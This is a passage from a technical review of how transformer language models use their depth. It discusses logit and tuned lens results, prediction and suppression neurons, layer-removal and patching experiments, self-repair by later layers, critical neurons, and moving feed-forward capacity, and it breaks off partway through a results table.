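The result is a provisional next-token distribution, whose entropy $-\sum_v p_l(v) \log p_l(v)$ measures the uncertainty of the prediction. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ nats if eight tokens share it equally. In the models tested, entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers and fell steadily from around the midpoint. One passage of the paper describes the KL divergence between provisional and final predictions as low before the midpoint, but a later passage describes it as declining from there. The later description fits the entropy results better, and Csordás and colleagues found the same decline in Llama 3.1 70B.

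The logit lens is less reliable in the early layers. Training fits the unembedding only to the last layer's output, so an early vector may contain a prediction in a form that this matrix can't decode. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) compared the logit lens with the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, which first converts each vector with a learned map, $A_l h_l + b_l$, trained to reproduce the final prediction. In the early layers, the top token was usually rare under the logit lens but very common under the tuned lens. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions at the first layer but only about a third of the model's final predictions. High entropy under the logit lens in these layers may therefore reflect a failure of the lens rather than uncertainty in the model's prediction.

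Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and then refine them. About 80% of the common-token predictions at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B had changed by the last layer. But the tuned lens could produce such guesses itself, since its constant $b_l$ can make it favour common tokens whatever the vector contains. To test for bias, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in its training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. This makes it less likely that the lens has simply learned too much from one common word. To show that the guesses come from the model, one would also need to give the lens vectors from unrelated prompts and check that the common tokens disappear.

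### Forming and sharpening the prediction

The evidence for the last two stages comes mainly from the weights of individual MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, so $w_{\text{out}} W_U$ gives its direct effect on every token's logit. Lad and colleagues call a neuron a prediction neuron if it strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and barely changes most others, and a suppression neuron if it strongly lowers the logits of a few. Both kinds have heavy-tailed effects (high kurtosis), with positive skew for prediction neurons and negative skew for suppression neurons.

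Prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint and were most common at about 85% of the model's depth. They became rarer in the final 10%, where suppression neurons outnumbered them. The provisional prediction approached the final one fastest where prediction neurons were becoming more common. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons. Both shares were several times those in GPT-2 and Pythia.

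The neuron counts and the logit lens are not independent evidence, because both rely on the unembedding matrix. Suppose a neuron in a middle layer raises the logit of "Paris" by activating another neuron ten layers later. The neuron count would include only the later neuron, and the logit lens would also show nothing until that layer. Both curves would change together wherever the model first represents the answer in a form the unembedding can use, even if much earlier layers had already determined it.

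Lad and colleagues also tested whether groups of these neurons carry a prediction together. They trained probes on the activations of 32 neurons to tell whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions, while groups of prediction neurons did better than the model. This supports the idea of an ensemble, but the comparison favours the probes because they were trained to answer one yes-or-no question with equally common answers, while the model has to predict the token itself.

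Their repetition test intervened on the model by running each of five neighbouring layers twice, in the order 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on. Doing this in the second half of a model lowered the entropy of its final prediction, and repeats at about 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. These results are consistent with layers that sharpen a prediction, but lower entropy only means greater confidence, and a layer could produce it by pushing the residual stream further in its current direction without removing any noise. Later studies of repetition, however, found that the best blocks to repeat were near the middle.

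Lad and colleagues found further evidence of a change near the midpoint by swapping neighbouring layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They compared what each sublayer then added to the residual stream with what it and its neighbours normally add. In the first half of the network, an MLP moved one place earlier produced output closer to that of the MLP it replaced than to its own usual output. In the second half, MLPs largely kept their usual output, which was nearly orthogonal to that of their neighbours. The later MLPs therefore seem more specialised and less dependent on their position.

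Apart from the repetition and swap tests, most of this evidence consists of quantities that rise or fall with depth. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that a layer may take part in several stages, and that tokens may follow different paths. The links between stages remain untested. For instance, if feature engineering depends on detokenization, switching off the word-joining heads should make the word-sense probes less accurate for multi-token words.

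### Two halves in Llama and Qwen

Csordás and colleagues divide the network into two parts. They ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 70B with ten GSM8K problems, and repeated many of them on the 8B and 405B versions and on Qwen 3 8B, 14B and 32B. They first measured the length of each layer's output relative to that of the residual stream it is added to.

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady in the first half, fell sharply around the middle, most steeply for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. As with Block Influence, growth of the residual stream may account for part of the fall.

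The direction of the layers' outputs changed at the same depth. Some early layers mostly reinforced what was in the residual stream, but after them, most layers in the first half added vectors that pointed partly against the stream, which would erase existing features. In the second half, the added vectors pointed partly along the stream, which would strengthen existing features. Csordás and colleagues caution that this measure can miss new features that a layer adds while it erases or strengthens others.

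They then separated a layer's effect on the current token from its effect on future ones. They chose a position in the text, skipped one layer for every token up to that position, and measured the changes only at later positions. For example, in "7 + 5 = 12, and 12 − 6 = 6", one could skip layer 50 for the tokens up to the first "12" and check whether the prediction of the final "6" changes. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B hardly affected later tokens, though a few layers near the top were exceptions. When they included the current token in the measurement, skipping late layers changed the output about as much as skipping early ones.

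Some of the decline follows from the transformer's design. A layer's output at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and the last layer has none. But layer 45 of an 80-layer model has 34 layers above it that could use its output, so the drop at the midpoint is something this model learned.

The claim that late layers matter as much for the current token rests on a score, which is the largest Euclidean distance between the normal and altered output distributions at any token of any prompt. Because the score is a maximum and cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$, a layer that ruins one prediction in a thousand can score as high as a layer that ruins all of them. Layers with equal scores can therefore do very different amounts of damage on average, so the scores are compatible with the U-shaped profile that Lad and colleagues found.

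Qwen 3 32B only partly fits this account. Its late layers also had little effect on future tokens, but its early layers seemed to work independently of results from earlier tokens. The model began using those results around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer appeared to transfer most of the information. It also used all its layers, and the early ones contributed less to the residual stream than the late ones.

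Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper models perform new kinds of computation by training linear maps to predict each layer's vectors in Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer's vectors in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model seems to spread the same sequence of steps over more layers. The result comes from one pair of related models, and the researchers recommend testing others. The match between layers also wouldn't reveal computation that only the larger model performs, because that would end up in the prediction error.

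### Easy tokens and hard problems

If a model solves a problem by combining intermediate results inside the network, problems with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

If layers 10 and 30 have equal effects and all others have none, the score is 20. If layer 30 has three times the effect of layer 10, the score is 25. The score did not rise with difficulty level on MATH or with the number of facts to combine on MQuAKE, a set of questions such as "Who is the spouse of the head of state of [country]?" There were 20 examples at each level, so a small trend could have gone undetected.

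They also replaced one token's vector at a given depth with an average vector and measured how much the answer changed. In an arithmetic prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers and operators stopped affecting the answer at around the middle layer, including those that belonged to later steps. The Qwen models used information from the tokens until a later layer, but that layer was also about the same for every step. Small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps, so the architecture allows it.

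Gupta and colleagues come to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They recorded the first layer at which the token that the model finally predicted became the top choice under the tuned lens. Their Pythia and Llama 3 models both have 32 layers:

| Token predicted | Model | Average layer at which it first ranks top |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B | About 5 |
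| Noun, verb or adjective | Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B | Close to 20 |
| One-token factual answer | Pythia 6.9B | 15 |
| One-token factual answer | Llama 3 8B | 20 |
| Three-token factual answer: first token | Pythia 6.9B | 27 |
| Three-token factual answer: second token | Pythia 6.9B | 20 |
| Three-token factual answer: third token | Pythia 6.9B | 12 |

The figures for facts cover only questions the model answered correctly. The last rows make sense because "City" is easy to predict after "New" and "York".

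The result for determiners is partly an artifact of the measurement. If the tuned lens ranks "the" first at almost every early layer, it will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is "the". Gupta and colleagues therefore also recorded the layer at which a token entered the top ranks and stayed there, and the order of the word classes was similar.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. One measures at which layer the eventual answer becomes detectable, and the other measures which layers influence later tokens. A prediction can be detectable at layer 5 while the remaining layers still adjust its probability. Gupta and colleagues also compare easy and hard tokens, whereas Csordás and colleagues compare easy and hard problems, whose answers may contain a similar mix of easy and hard tokens.

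### When the answer takes shape

Patching can test whether a model settles one part of an answer before another. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, applied it to translation in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. They ran one prompt that asked for the German word for "book" in Italian and another that asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They then copied the last token's vector from the first run into the second:

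| Layer of the patch | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| From about 16 | "Book" in Italian |

As in Variengien and Winsor's experiments, the middle row is informative. It shows that the last token's vector determines the output language before it receives the concept to translate. The same pattern appeared in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-70B.

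Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the concept itself is tied to a language. They patched the word to be translated with the average of its vectors from prompts in five language pairs. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have impaired the translation. Instead, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose. This is good evidence for a shared concept in simple translation prompts, the only kind they tried.

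Gupta and colleagues suggest a different pair of steps for multiple-choice questions. In the first half of the network, the valid options rise to the top ranks under the tuned lens, and in the second half the model chooses among them. They checked this by copying the last token's vector from a sentiment question, answered "positive" or "negative", into an MMLU question. Pythia 6.9B still answered A, B, C or D after an early patch, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a later one. This confirms that the last token's vector comes to specify the type of answer partway through the network, but not that the model starts choosing only then. A model that picked its answer as soon as it had the options would give the same result. The switch came where the tuned lens predicted in three of the four models, but not in Llama 3 8B.

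*Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) puts the main change later. The study used 144 prompts of the form "Four months from May is" with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. An input edit moved the vector for "May" towards that of another month by adding the difference between the two months' average vectors. A prediction edit moved the last token's vector from the month the model was about to predict towards another. Input edits worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and prediction edits in the last third. Editing the number of months instead of the starting month gave a similar result.

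As with patching, the design guarantees the results at the very end of the network, so the informative result is where one edit takes over from the other. Haim and McNamee also tried changing only the direction of a vector or only its length. In the late layers, changing the direction of the last token's vector was enough to change the prediction, while changing the length never worked. The design largely explains why changing the length failed, because the sublayers and the unembedding all read a normalised copy of the stream. Changing only the direction of the input vectors also failed at every depth, though this edit replaced the whole direction with an average one and may have destroyed other information the model needed.

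Other models stop relying on the input tokens much earlier. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to judge whether statements follow from a set of facts and rules. They replaced the vectors of the first sentence with those of a different sentence and asked about the new content. This replacement had little effect from layer 4 of 12 in GPT-2, and its effect also dropped sharply at layer 4 of 24 in the DeepSeek model. At the same depth, replacing only the vector of the full stop after the sentence became most effective in both models. Information from the sentence had apparently moved to the full stop, so the sentence's own tokens mattered less in later layers.

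### Where the boundaries agree

Relative depth makes these accounts easier to compare:

| Study | Model | What changes | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues | DeepSeek, 24 layers | Editing the first sentence loses much of its effect | 0.17 |
| Chauhan and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Editing the first sentence loses most of its effect | 0.33 |
| Dumas and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | The last token fixes the output language | 0.38 |
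| Variengien and Winsor | Pythia-2.8b | The last token encodes the question | 0.47 |
| Dumas and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | The last token encodes the concept | 0.50 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Four models | The answer options reach the top ranks | Usually by 0.5 |
| Lad and colleagues | 16 models | Prediction neurons appear | About 0.5 |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | Layers stop affecting later tokens | About 0.5 |
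| Csordás and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B | Layers start using results from earlier tokens | About 0.63 |
| Haim and McNamee | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters | Prediction edits replace input edits | About 0.67 |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Skipping a block does little harm | 0.69 |
| Lad and colleagues | 16 models | Prediction neurons are most common | 0.85 |

Many of the values are near 0.5. This agreement is most convincing among the patching studies, because they use similar interventions on the last token. In the other rows, "about the middle" refers to several different events. Some of these events are gradual, so their exact position depends on the cutoff a researcher chooses.

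The clearest disagreement is about Llama 3.1 8B. Csordás and colleagues found that erasing a token's vector had little effect after the middle of the network, while Haim and McNamee could still change the answer by editing the starting month until about two thirds of the way through. The tasks may explain the difference, since the first result comes from an example of ordinary arithmetic and the second from a task about months. If so, the depth after which such edits have little effect depends on the prompt, even within one model. This would fit Variengien and Winsor's finding that most models set up simple copying tasks earlier than other tasks.

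The accounts also differ on how many boundaries there are. Csordás and colleagues, like Haim and McNamee, need only one, between processing the context and forming the prediction. The first two of Lad and colleagues' four stages fall before this boundary, and the last two fall after it. The evidence for this main division is better than for the finer ones, because several interventions on individual prompts support it.

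### Stages without a U

A division of labour doesn't by itself produce a U-shaped profile. The profile depends on how many layers share each stage and how well the others can make up for a missing one. Take an invented 32-layer model in which removing a whole stage costs the amounts below, and suppose that the layers of a stage share its work equally and their effects add up:

| Stage | Rise in loss without the whole stage (nats) | Layers in model A | Rise per layer in A | Layers in model B | Rise per layer in B |
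|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining tokens | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 8 | 0.38 |
| Building features | 6.0 | 20 | 0.3 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Forming a prediction | 2.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Sharpening it | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8 | 0.19 |

Models A and B go through the same stages, and the second stage matters most in both. But removing one layer at a time gives model A a U-shaped importance profile, while model B's profile peaks before the middle. The stages can therefore explain a U-shaped profile only if the work at the two ends is also concentrated in a few layers, or if other layers can't do it.

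Lad and colleagues claim that layer 0 alone converts embeddings into the form that the rest of the network uses. Their account of the output end is less specific. Suppression neurons are concentrated in the last few layers, but several layers could share the work of sharpening the prediction, so losing one might do little harm.

The middle layers can be essential as a group even where removing any one of them has little effect. When Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers of Llama2-7B with copies of the central one, the model's performance soon fell to the level of random guessing. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* gave models sequences that follow the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", and trained probes to recognise the rule from what each layer adds to the stream. Probes trained on one set of words worked best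 on the other set in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify.

The same study ranked the attention heads of Gemma 3 12B by how much they appeared to combine information rather than preserve it. Removing the heads that combined most reduced accuracy more than removing heads at random, and removing those that preserved most did the least harm. In the Qwen3 model that the study examined in detail, the heads that combined most were concentrated in the middle layers. The ranking is a rough guide to what the heads do, because it relied on only ten GSM8K questions and used the size of each head's output instead of its content.

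The middle layers also do not always contribute equally. Chauhan and colleagues replaced one layer's output with another's and found that the middle layers were the hardest to substitute in GPT-2 and Gemma, whereas layers in DeepSeek became more interchangeable with depth. The spikes that Nepal and colleagues found in mathematics are a more extreme example of unequal contribution.

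## What the residual architecture predicts without any division of labour

Even if all layers did the same kind of work, their importance could vary with depth, because a layer's position determines how many later layers use its output and how many can make up for its loss.

### The first-order effect of a removal

Let $f_k = a_k + m_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. Removing the layer changes the stream after it by $-f_k$. If this change is small, each later layer $j$ turns a change $\delta$ in its input into a change $(\mathbf{I} + J_j)\,\delta$ in its output. The identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ represents the stream, which carries $\delta$ past the layer unaltered. The Jacobian $J_j$ describes how the vector that layer $j$ adds responds to small changes in its input. Multiplying these effects together and comparing the result with the gradient of the loss gives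 a first-order estimate of the layer's importance:

$$I_k \approx -\left\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L},\ (\mathbf{I}+J_{L-1})\cdots(\mathbf{I}+J_{k+1})\,f_k \right\rangle$$

Abbes and colleagues give this formula, averaged over texts, but without the minus sign that a removal requires. The vector $f_k$ is what the layer wrote, the product describes how later layers transform it, and the gradient shows whether the result affects the prediction. If the product turns the layer's output perpendicular to the gradient, removing the layer has no first-order effect, even if that output is long.

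The product can make either early or late layers matter more. Suppose a 32-layer model has a stream with only one component. If every layer amplifies a change by 10%, a change made by layer 0 is 19 times as large when it reaches the output, while a change made by the last layer keeps its original size. If every layer instead dampens changes by 5%, the change from layer 0 shrinks to a fifth, and the last layer matters most. In a real model, the matrices can also rotate a change or make parts of it cancel. Abbes and colleagues therefore say that the formula does not imply that early layers dominate. They still expect a bias towards the input end, because an early output passes through more layers and helps to form the representations that later layers use.

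They also prove a lower bound on the first half's share of the damage:

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + L(1+\beta)^L}$$

Here $\kappa$ is roughly how many times longer the first layer's output is than the others', and $\beta$ limits the strength of the Jacobians. With 32 layers, $\kappa = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is 1.5%, so it guarantees almost nothing. As evidence that $\kappa$ is large, Abbes and colleagues cite their finding that skipping layer 0 accounts for 62% of the summed damage, but that is the result the theorem is meant to explain.

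The product and the final gradient together give the gradient at the layer's own output, so the formula simplifies to $-\langle \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h_{k+1},\, f_k\rangle$. Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's output and the gradient in Pythia 6.9B. At every layer it was negative at least 95% of the time, so removing any layer should nearly always do some harm. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but those between random vectors of the same dimension rarely reach 0.0006. The importance profile also depends on the lengths of the two vectors, so the cosines alone don't determine it.

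The estimate becomes unreliable when the removed output is large, because the neglected terms grow with the square of its length. It also fails when the model is already almost certain. In the earlier example of two layers that each add 4 to the right token's lead, the loss is nearly flat at a lead of 8. The estimate gives a rise of 0.0013 nats for removing one layer and 0.0027 for removing both, but the true rises are 0.018 and 0.69.

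Gradients can also miss components that compensate for each other, because a small change to either one may not change the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports such cases among attention scores in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and describes a corrected gradient that gives these scores more weight.

### Counting routes

Multiplying out the product gives one term for each route from layer $k$ to the output. In a 32-layer model, layer 0 has $2^{31}$ onward routes, about two billion, and the last layer has one. But later layers have more routes leading in. In a model with $L$ layers, layer $k$ has $2^k$ routes leading in and $2^{L-1-k}$ leading out, so $2^{L-1}$ routes pass through each layer, half of the total.

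Veit and colleagues' view of residual networks as ensembles of routes predicts a flat profile. The profile stays flat even if short routes get more weight, because every layer is on the same number of routes of any given length. This view is only a rough picture of a real network, because a network's output is a plain sum over routes only if its layers are linear.

An ensemble should get worse gradually as it loses members, and Veit and colleagues found that their 54-module image network did. Deleting ten modules leaves only one route in 1,024, yet the error rate was still around 20%. When they swapped random pairs of modules, the error also rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled. Most routes run through 19 to 35 modules, but those longer than about 20 contributed little gradient during training, so they concluded that the effective routes are fairly short.

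*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers support for the view that a deep residual network works as an ensemble of shallow ones. A shallow, wide network with 14 layers and ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42% on a standard image test, against 6.37% for the better of two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters. This shows that a shallow network can match a deep one, but not that the deep one works as an ensemble. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argue from a theoretical model that most of the ensemble's weight starts on routes shorter than half the network's depth and moves to longer ones during training.

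The middle of a transformer fits the ensemble view reasonably well. When Sun and colleagues skipped or reordered middle layers of Llama2-7B, its scores generally fell gradually. The collapse after removing layer 0 does not fit that view. Belrose and colleagues say that Veit and colleagues also found the first layer exceptionally important, but the text of Veit and colleagues' paper singles out only the modules that reduce the image's resolution.

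### Dilution

A steady decline in importance can come from the growth of the stream alone. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and each of 32 layers adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to everything already there. By Pythagoras, the stream has length $\sqrt{k+1}$ when it reaches layer $k$, so that layer's relative contribution is $1/\sqrt{k+1}$:

| Layer | Length of the stream before it | Relative contribution | Turn in the stream just after it if removed |
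|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45° |
| 8 (the ninth) | 3.00 | 0.33 | 18° |
| 31 (the thirty-second) | 5.66 | 0.18 | 10° |

The 33 vectors are equally long, so removing any layer's vector turns the final stream by the same 10° if the other layers' outputs stay the same. But removing layer 0 also turns the input of all 31 later layers, by 45° at layer 1 and by about 10° at layer 31, while removing layer 31 changes no other layer's input. If damage increases with this disturbance, importance falls steadily with depth, and a rise in importance at the last layers must have another cause.

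Real layers don't add vectors of equal length, and Csordás and colleagues found that relative contributions in Llama 3.1 70B rise again in the last few layers. Dilution also can't explain the increase in damage from layer 1 onwards that Chen and Wei found in two 80-layer models.

### Repair by later layers

Importance could rise at the last layer because no later layer can make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates two effects of replacing a component's output. The direct effect is the change in the model's output when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect, which removal experiments measure, also includes the responses of later components.

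"The Hydra Effect" tested Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts. Each test replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer at the last token with its output from another prompt, and recorded the logit of the token the intact model ranked first. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 caused the attention of layer 20 to contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

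Compensation by later layers could produce the right-hand side of a U even if the last layer did nothing special. Suppose removing any layer directly lowers the correct token's logit by 1. If later layers restore 70% of that loss for a middle layer, the measured drop is 0.3, while the drop for the last layer is 1.0 because no later layer can compensate. McGrath and colleagues found that very late layers have only a direct effect, as this account requires. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so they matter through what later layers do with their output.

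The last layer does get some help, however. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads and found partial repair even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where attention and the MLP run in parallel and no component comes afterwards. The final normalisation does the repairing. It divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length, and if the replacement shortens the stream, the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If $D$ is the direct effect of losing the head, the right token's logit changes by

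$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. They measured it on the 2% of tokens for which each head mattered most. The change in divisor scales all the logits by the same factor, so it can't by itself return a token to first place.

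Replacing the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M with an output from another text shortened the residual stream on 91% of such tokens, compared with 99% for an average output and 100% for zero. Part of the apparent repair therefore depends on which replacement the experimenter chooses.

Other repair comes from components that were counteracting the removed one. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this repair, and that these neurons differ from prompt to prompt. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

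They tentatively suggest that models have real backups because many components refine the prediction in turn. The first head able to do a task would do it and leave a signal that it is done. If that head were missing, the signal would be missing too, and a later head would do the task instead. In GPT-2 Medium, one head contributed less when its own output was fed back into its input, which fits this idea. But heads that find the previous token or continue a repeated sequence do not seem to have backups, perhaps because the model always needs them.

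### Testing whether a layer is backed up or unimportant

A layer's direct effect is measured by removing the layer while holding later components at their original outputs. If this does much more harm than ordinary removal, later components are compensating for the missing layer in the ordinary case. A small direct effect doesn't prove that a layer is unimportant, because early layers affect the output almost entirely through later ones.

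A second approach is to remove the suspected backups too. Removing a backup should cost more once the component it covers for has gone, while removing an unrelated component should cost about the same as before. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 Small on sentences in which the model must give the name of the person receiving something. The experiment weakened the main name-copying heads by degrees and measured how far the lead of the right name fell when another set of heads was also removed:

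| Main heads weakened by | Lead of the right name | Further loss without the backup heads | Further loss without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

The backup heads matter about twice as much when the main heads are removed, so their small effect in the intact model understates what they can do. This is good evidence that some heads back up others on one task, but it doesn't show how much repair occurs when a whole layer is missing.

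*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examines whole layers, though in transformers that make predictions from tabular data. It compares a model's prediction immediately after a skipped layer with its final prediction. Performance often dropped and then recovered in later layers, but in one model, TabPFN 2.5, it typically did not recover from changes to early layers. Having many later layers therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will compensate for a change to an early one.

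Removing several layers' contributions together can also raise the loss by less than the sum of the separate increases. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers twice, and removed what the second pass added. Removing this from layers 7, 8 and 9 separately raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat, but removing it from all three together raised the loss by only 8.07. Mutual backup would have made the joint increase larger than the sum. For layers 7, 11 and 15, which are further apart, the joint increase of 16.49 almost equalled the sum of 16.32. These figures concern repeated passes, so they don't rule out backup between ordinary layers.

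Some apparent repair may be an artifact of the ablation method. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares replacements by how far they push an activation from its normal range, and finds that setting it to zero can push it well outside. A useful test of the U-shaped profile would replace each layer's output with outputs from other texts, once with later layers free to respond and once with them frozen. If the rise in importance at the final layers shrinks when later layers are frozen, unequal repair explains at least part of that rise.

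### What could set the ends apart

Early layers in Chinchilla 7B have large total effects but tiny direct effects, which fits Lad and colleagues' view of layer 0 as an extension of the embedding. If later layers depend on input in a form that only layer 0 produces, skipping it disrupts them all. But many early layers show this pattern, so the pattern doesn't explain why layer 0 is so much more important than layer 1.

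A small number of neurons might cause some of the damage at both ends. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added noise to the embedding of a short text and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They set the highest-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 neurons. These were mostly in the outer layers, at the MLP matrix that writes to the residual stream.

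Three neurons were enough to raise Gemma-7B's perplexity from 10 to $6 \times 10^{21}$, a loss of about 50 nats. Guessing evenly among all tokens would give a much lower loss, so Gemma must have put almost all its probability on wrong tokens. This looks like a different failure from the one Lad and colleagues saw without layer 0, where the models spread their probability widely.

The neurons also do their damage together. In two Llama 3.2 models with four critical neurons each, Qin and colleagues tested every combination:

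| Neurons set to zero | Highest perplexity, 1B model | Highest perplexity, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Any three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The importance profile therefore depends on whether the whole set of neurons lies in one layer. If it does, removing that layer should cause a collapse. If the neurons are spread over several layers, removing any one layer leaves some of them working and may do little harm. Qin and colleagues attribute the concentration in the outer layers to bottlenecks there and redundant pathways in the middle, but they don't test this.

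They do show that rounding error does not cause the collapse, which was the same at three levels of numerical precision. The critical neurons are also not simply the most active ones, since no comparable set turned up among the first 1,000 neurons ranked by activation size.

Very large activations are a related possible explanation. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two components so large that they dominate the variation in the residual stream. These activations may be connected to attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first in the text) that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. If many heads rely on one of these activations, removing the layer that creates it would disturb them all. A late layer that removes the activation before the unembedding could matter too. This would produce spikes at particular layers rather than a smooth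 U. One could test this by skipping the layer, adding back only its large components, and measuring how much of the damage disappears.

The last layer must also produce output in the form that the unembedding requires. Belrose and colleagues found that the pattern of variation in the residual stream often changes sharply at the final layer, so some of the damage from skipping it could come from a mismatch of form rather than lost information. Comparing the logit lens with the tuned lens just before the last layer would distinguish the two causes. Applying the logit lens there is the same as skipping the layer, so any damage that the tuned lens repairs comes from the mismatch.

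The tuned lens gave much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models tested, so mismatch is a problem at intermediate depths. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens until the end of the network. In Pythia 6.9B, though, skipping the last layer hardly changed perplexity, so there is little damage there for a mismatch to explain.

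## Models trained with different layouts, and other architectures

Removing a layer from a trained model shows whether that model depends on it, but a model trained without that layer might have learned to do the same computation in other layers. Testing whether transformers need a layer at a particular position therefore requires training a model without one there.

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of a trained model, and let $\theta_{-k}$ be any weights for the same model without layer $k$. Importance by removal, $I_k$, keeps the trained weights of the remaining layers. The need for the position, $U_k$, lets them change:

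$$U_k = \min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_{-k}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*)$$

The minimum is taken over all weights of the smaller model, including those left after removing layer $k$ from the trained model, so $U_k \le I_k$ if training finds the best weights. If removing a layer from a trained model raises the loss only slightly, training without that layer should too. But a high $I_k$ doesn't imply a high $U_k$. Removing layer 0 from a trained model might raise the loss by 5 nats, while a model trained without it might do the same computation in layer 1 and have a loss only 0.01 nats higher.

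### Moving the feed-forward capacity

Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained models that had no feed-forward sublayers in some layers and wider ones in the rest, while keeping attention in every layer and the total number of parameters the same. A 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, for example, had 28 feed-forward sublayers with 7,201 hidden units each, instead of 40 with 5,040 each. Depending on the model, the wider sublayers were in the first, middle or last part of the stack.

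Concentrating the feed-forward networks in 10–30% of the layers nearly always made the model worse, but many layouts that used 70% or 90% of the layers beat the standard one. Ikeda and colleagues recommend the middle 70%. Averaged across several tasks, this layout improved on the standard one by 3.78% in the 12-layer model with 285 million parameters, 1.81% in the 24-layer model with 570 million, 3.36% in the 40-layer model with 570 million, and 1.29% in the model with 1.2 billion. These are relative gains, so a rise in accuracy from 30% to 30.6% counts as 2%. Two other layouts did slightly better in particular models. Using the last 90% of the layers gained 4.72% in the 12-layer model, and using the first 90% gained 3.41% in the 40-layer model with 570 million parameters.

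Ikeda and colleagues then trained two of the sizes for longer, with a different learning-rate schedule. The table gives the average improvement over the standard layout. One unit of training is about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model and amount of training | First 70% | Middle 70% | Last 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285M, 1 unit | −1.08% | +3.48% | +3.23% |
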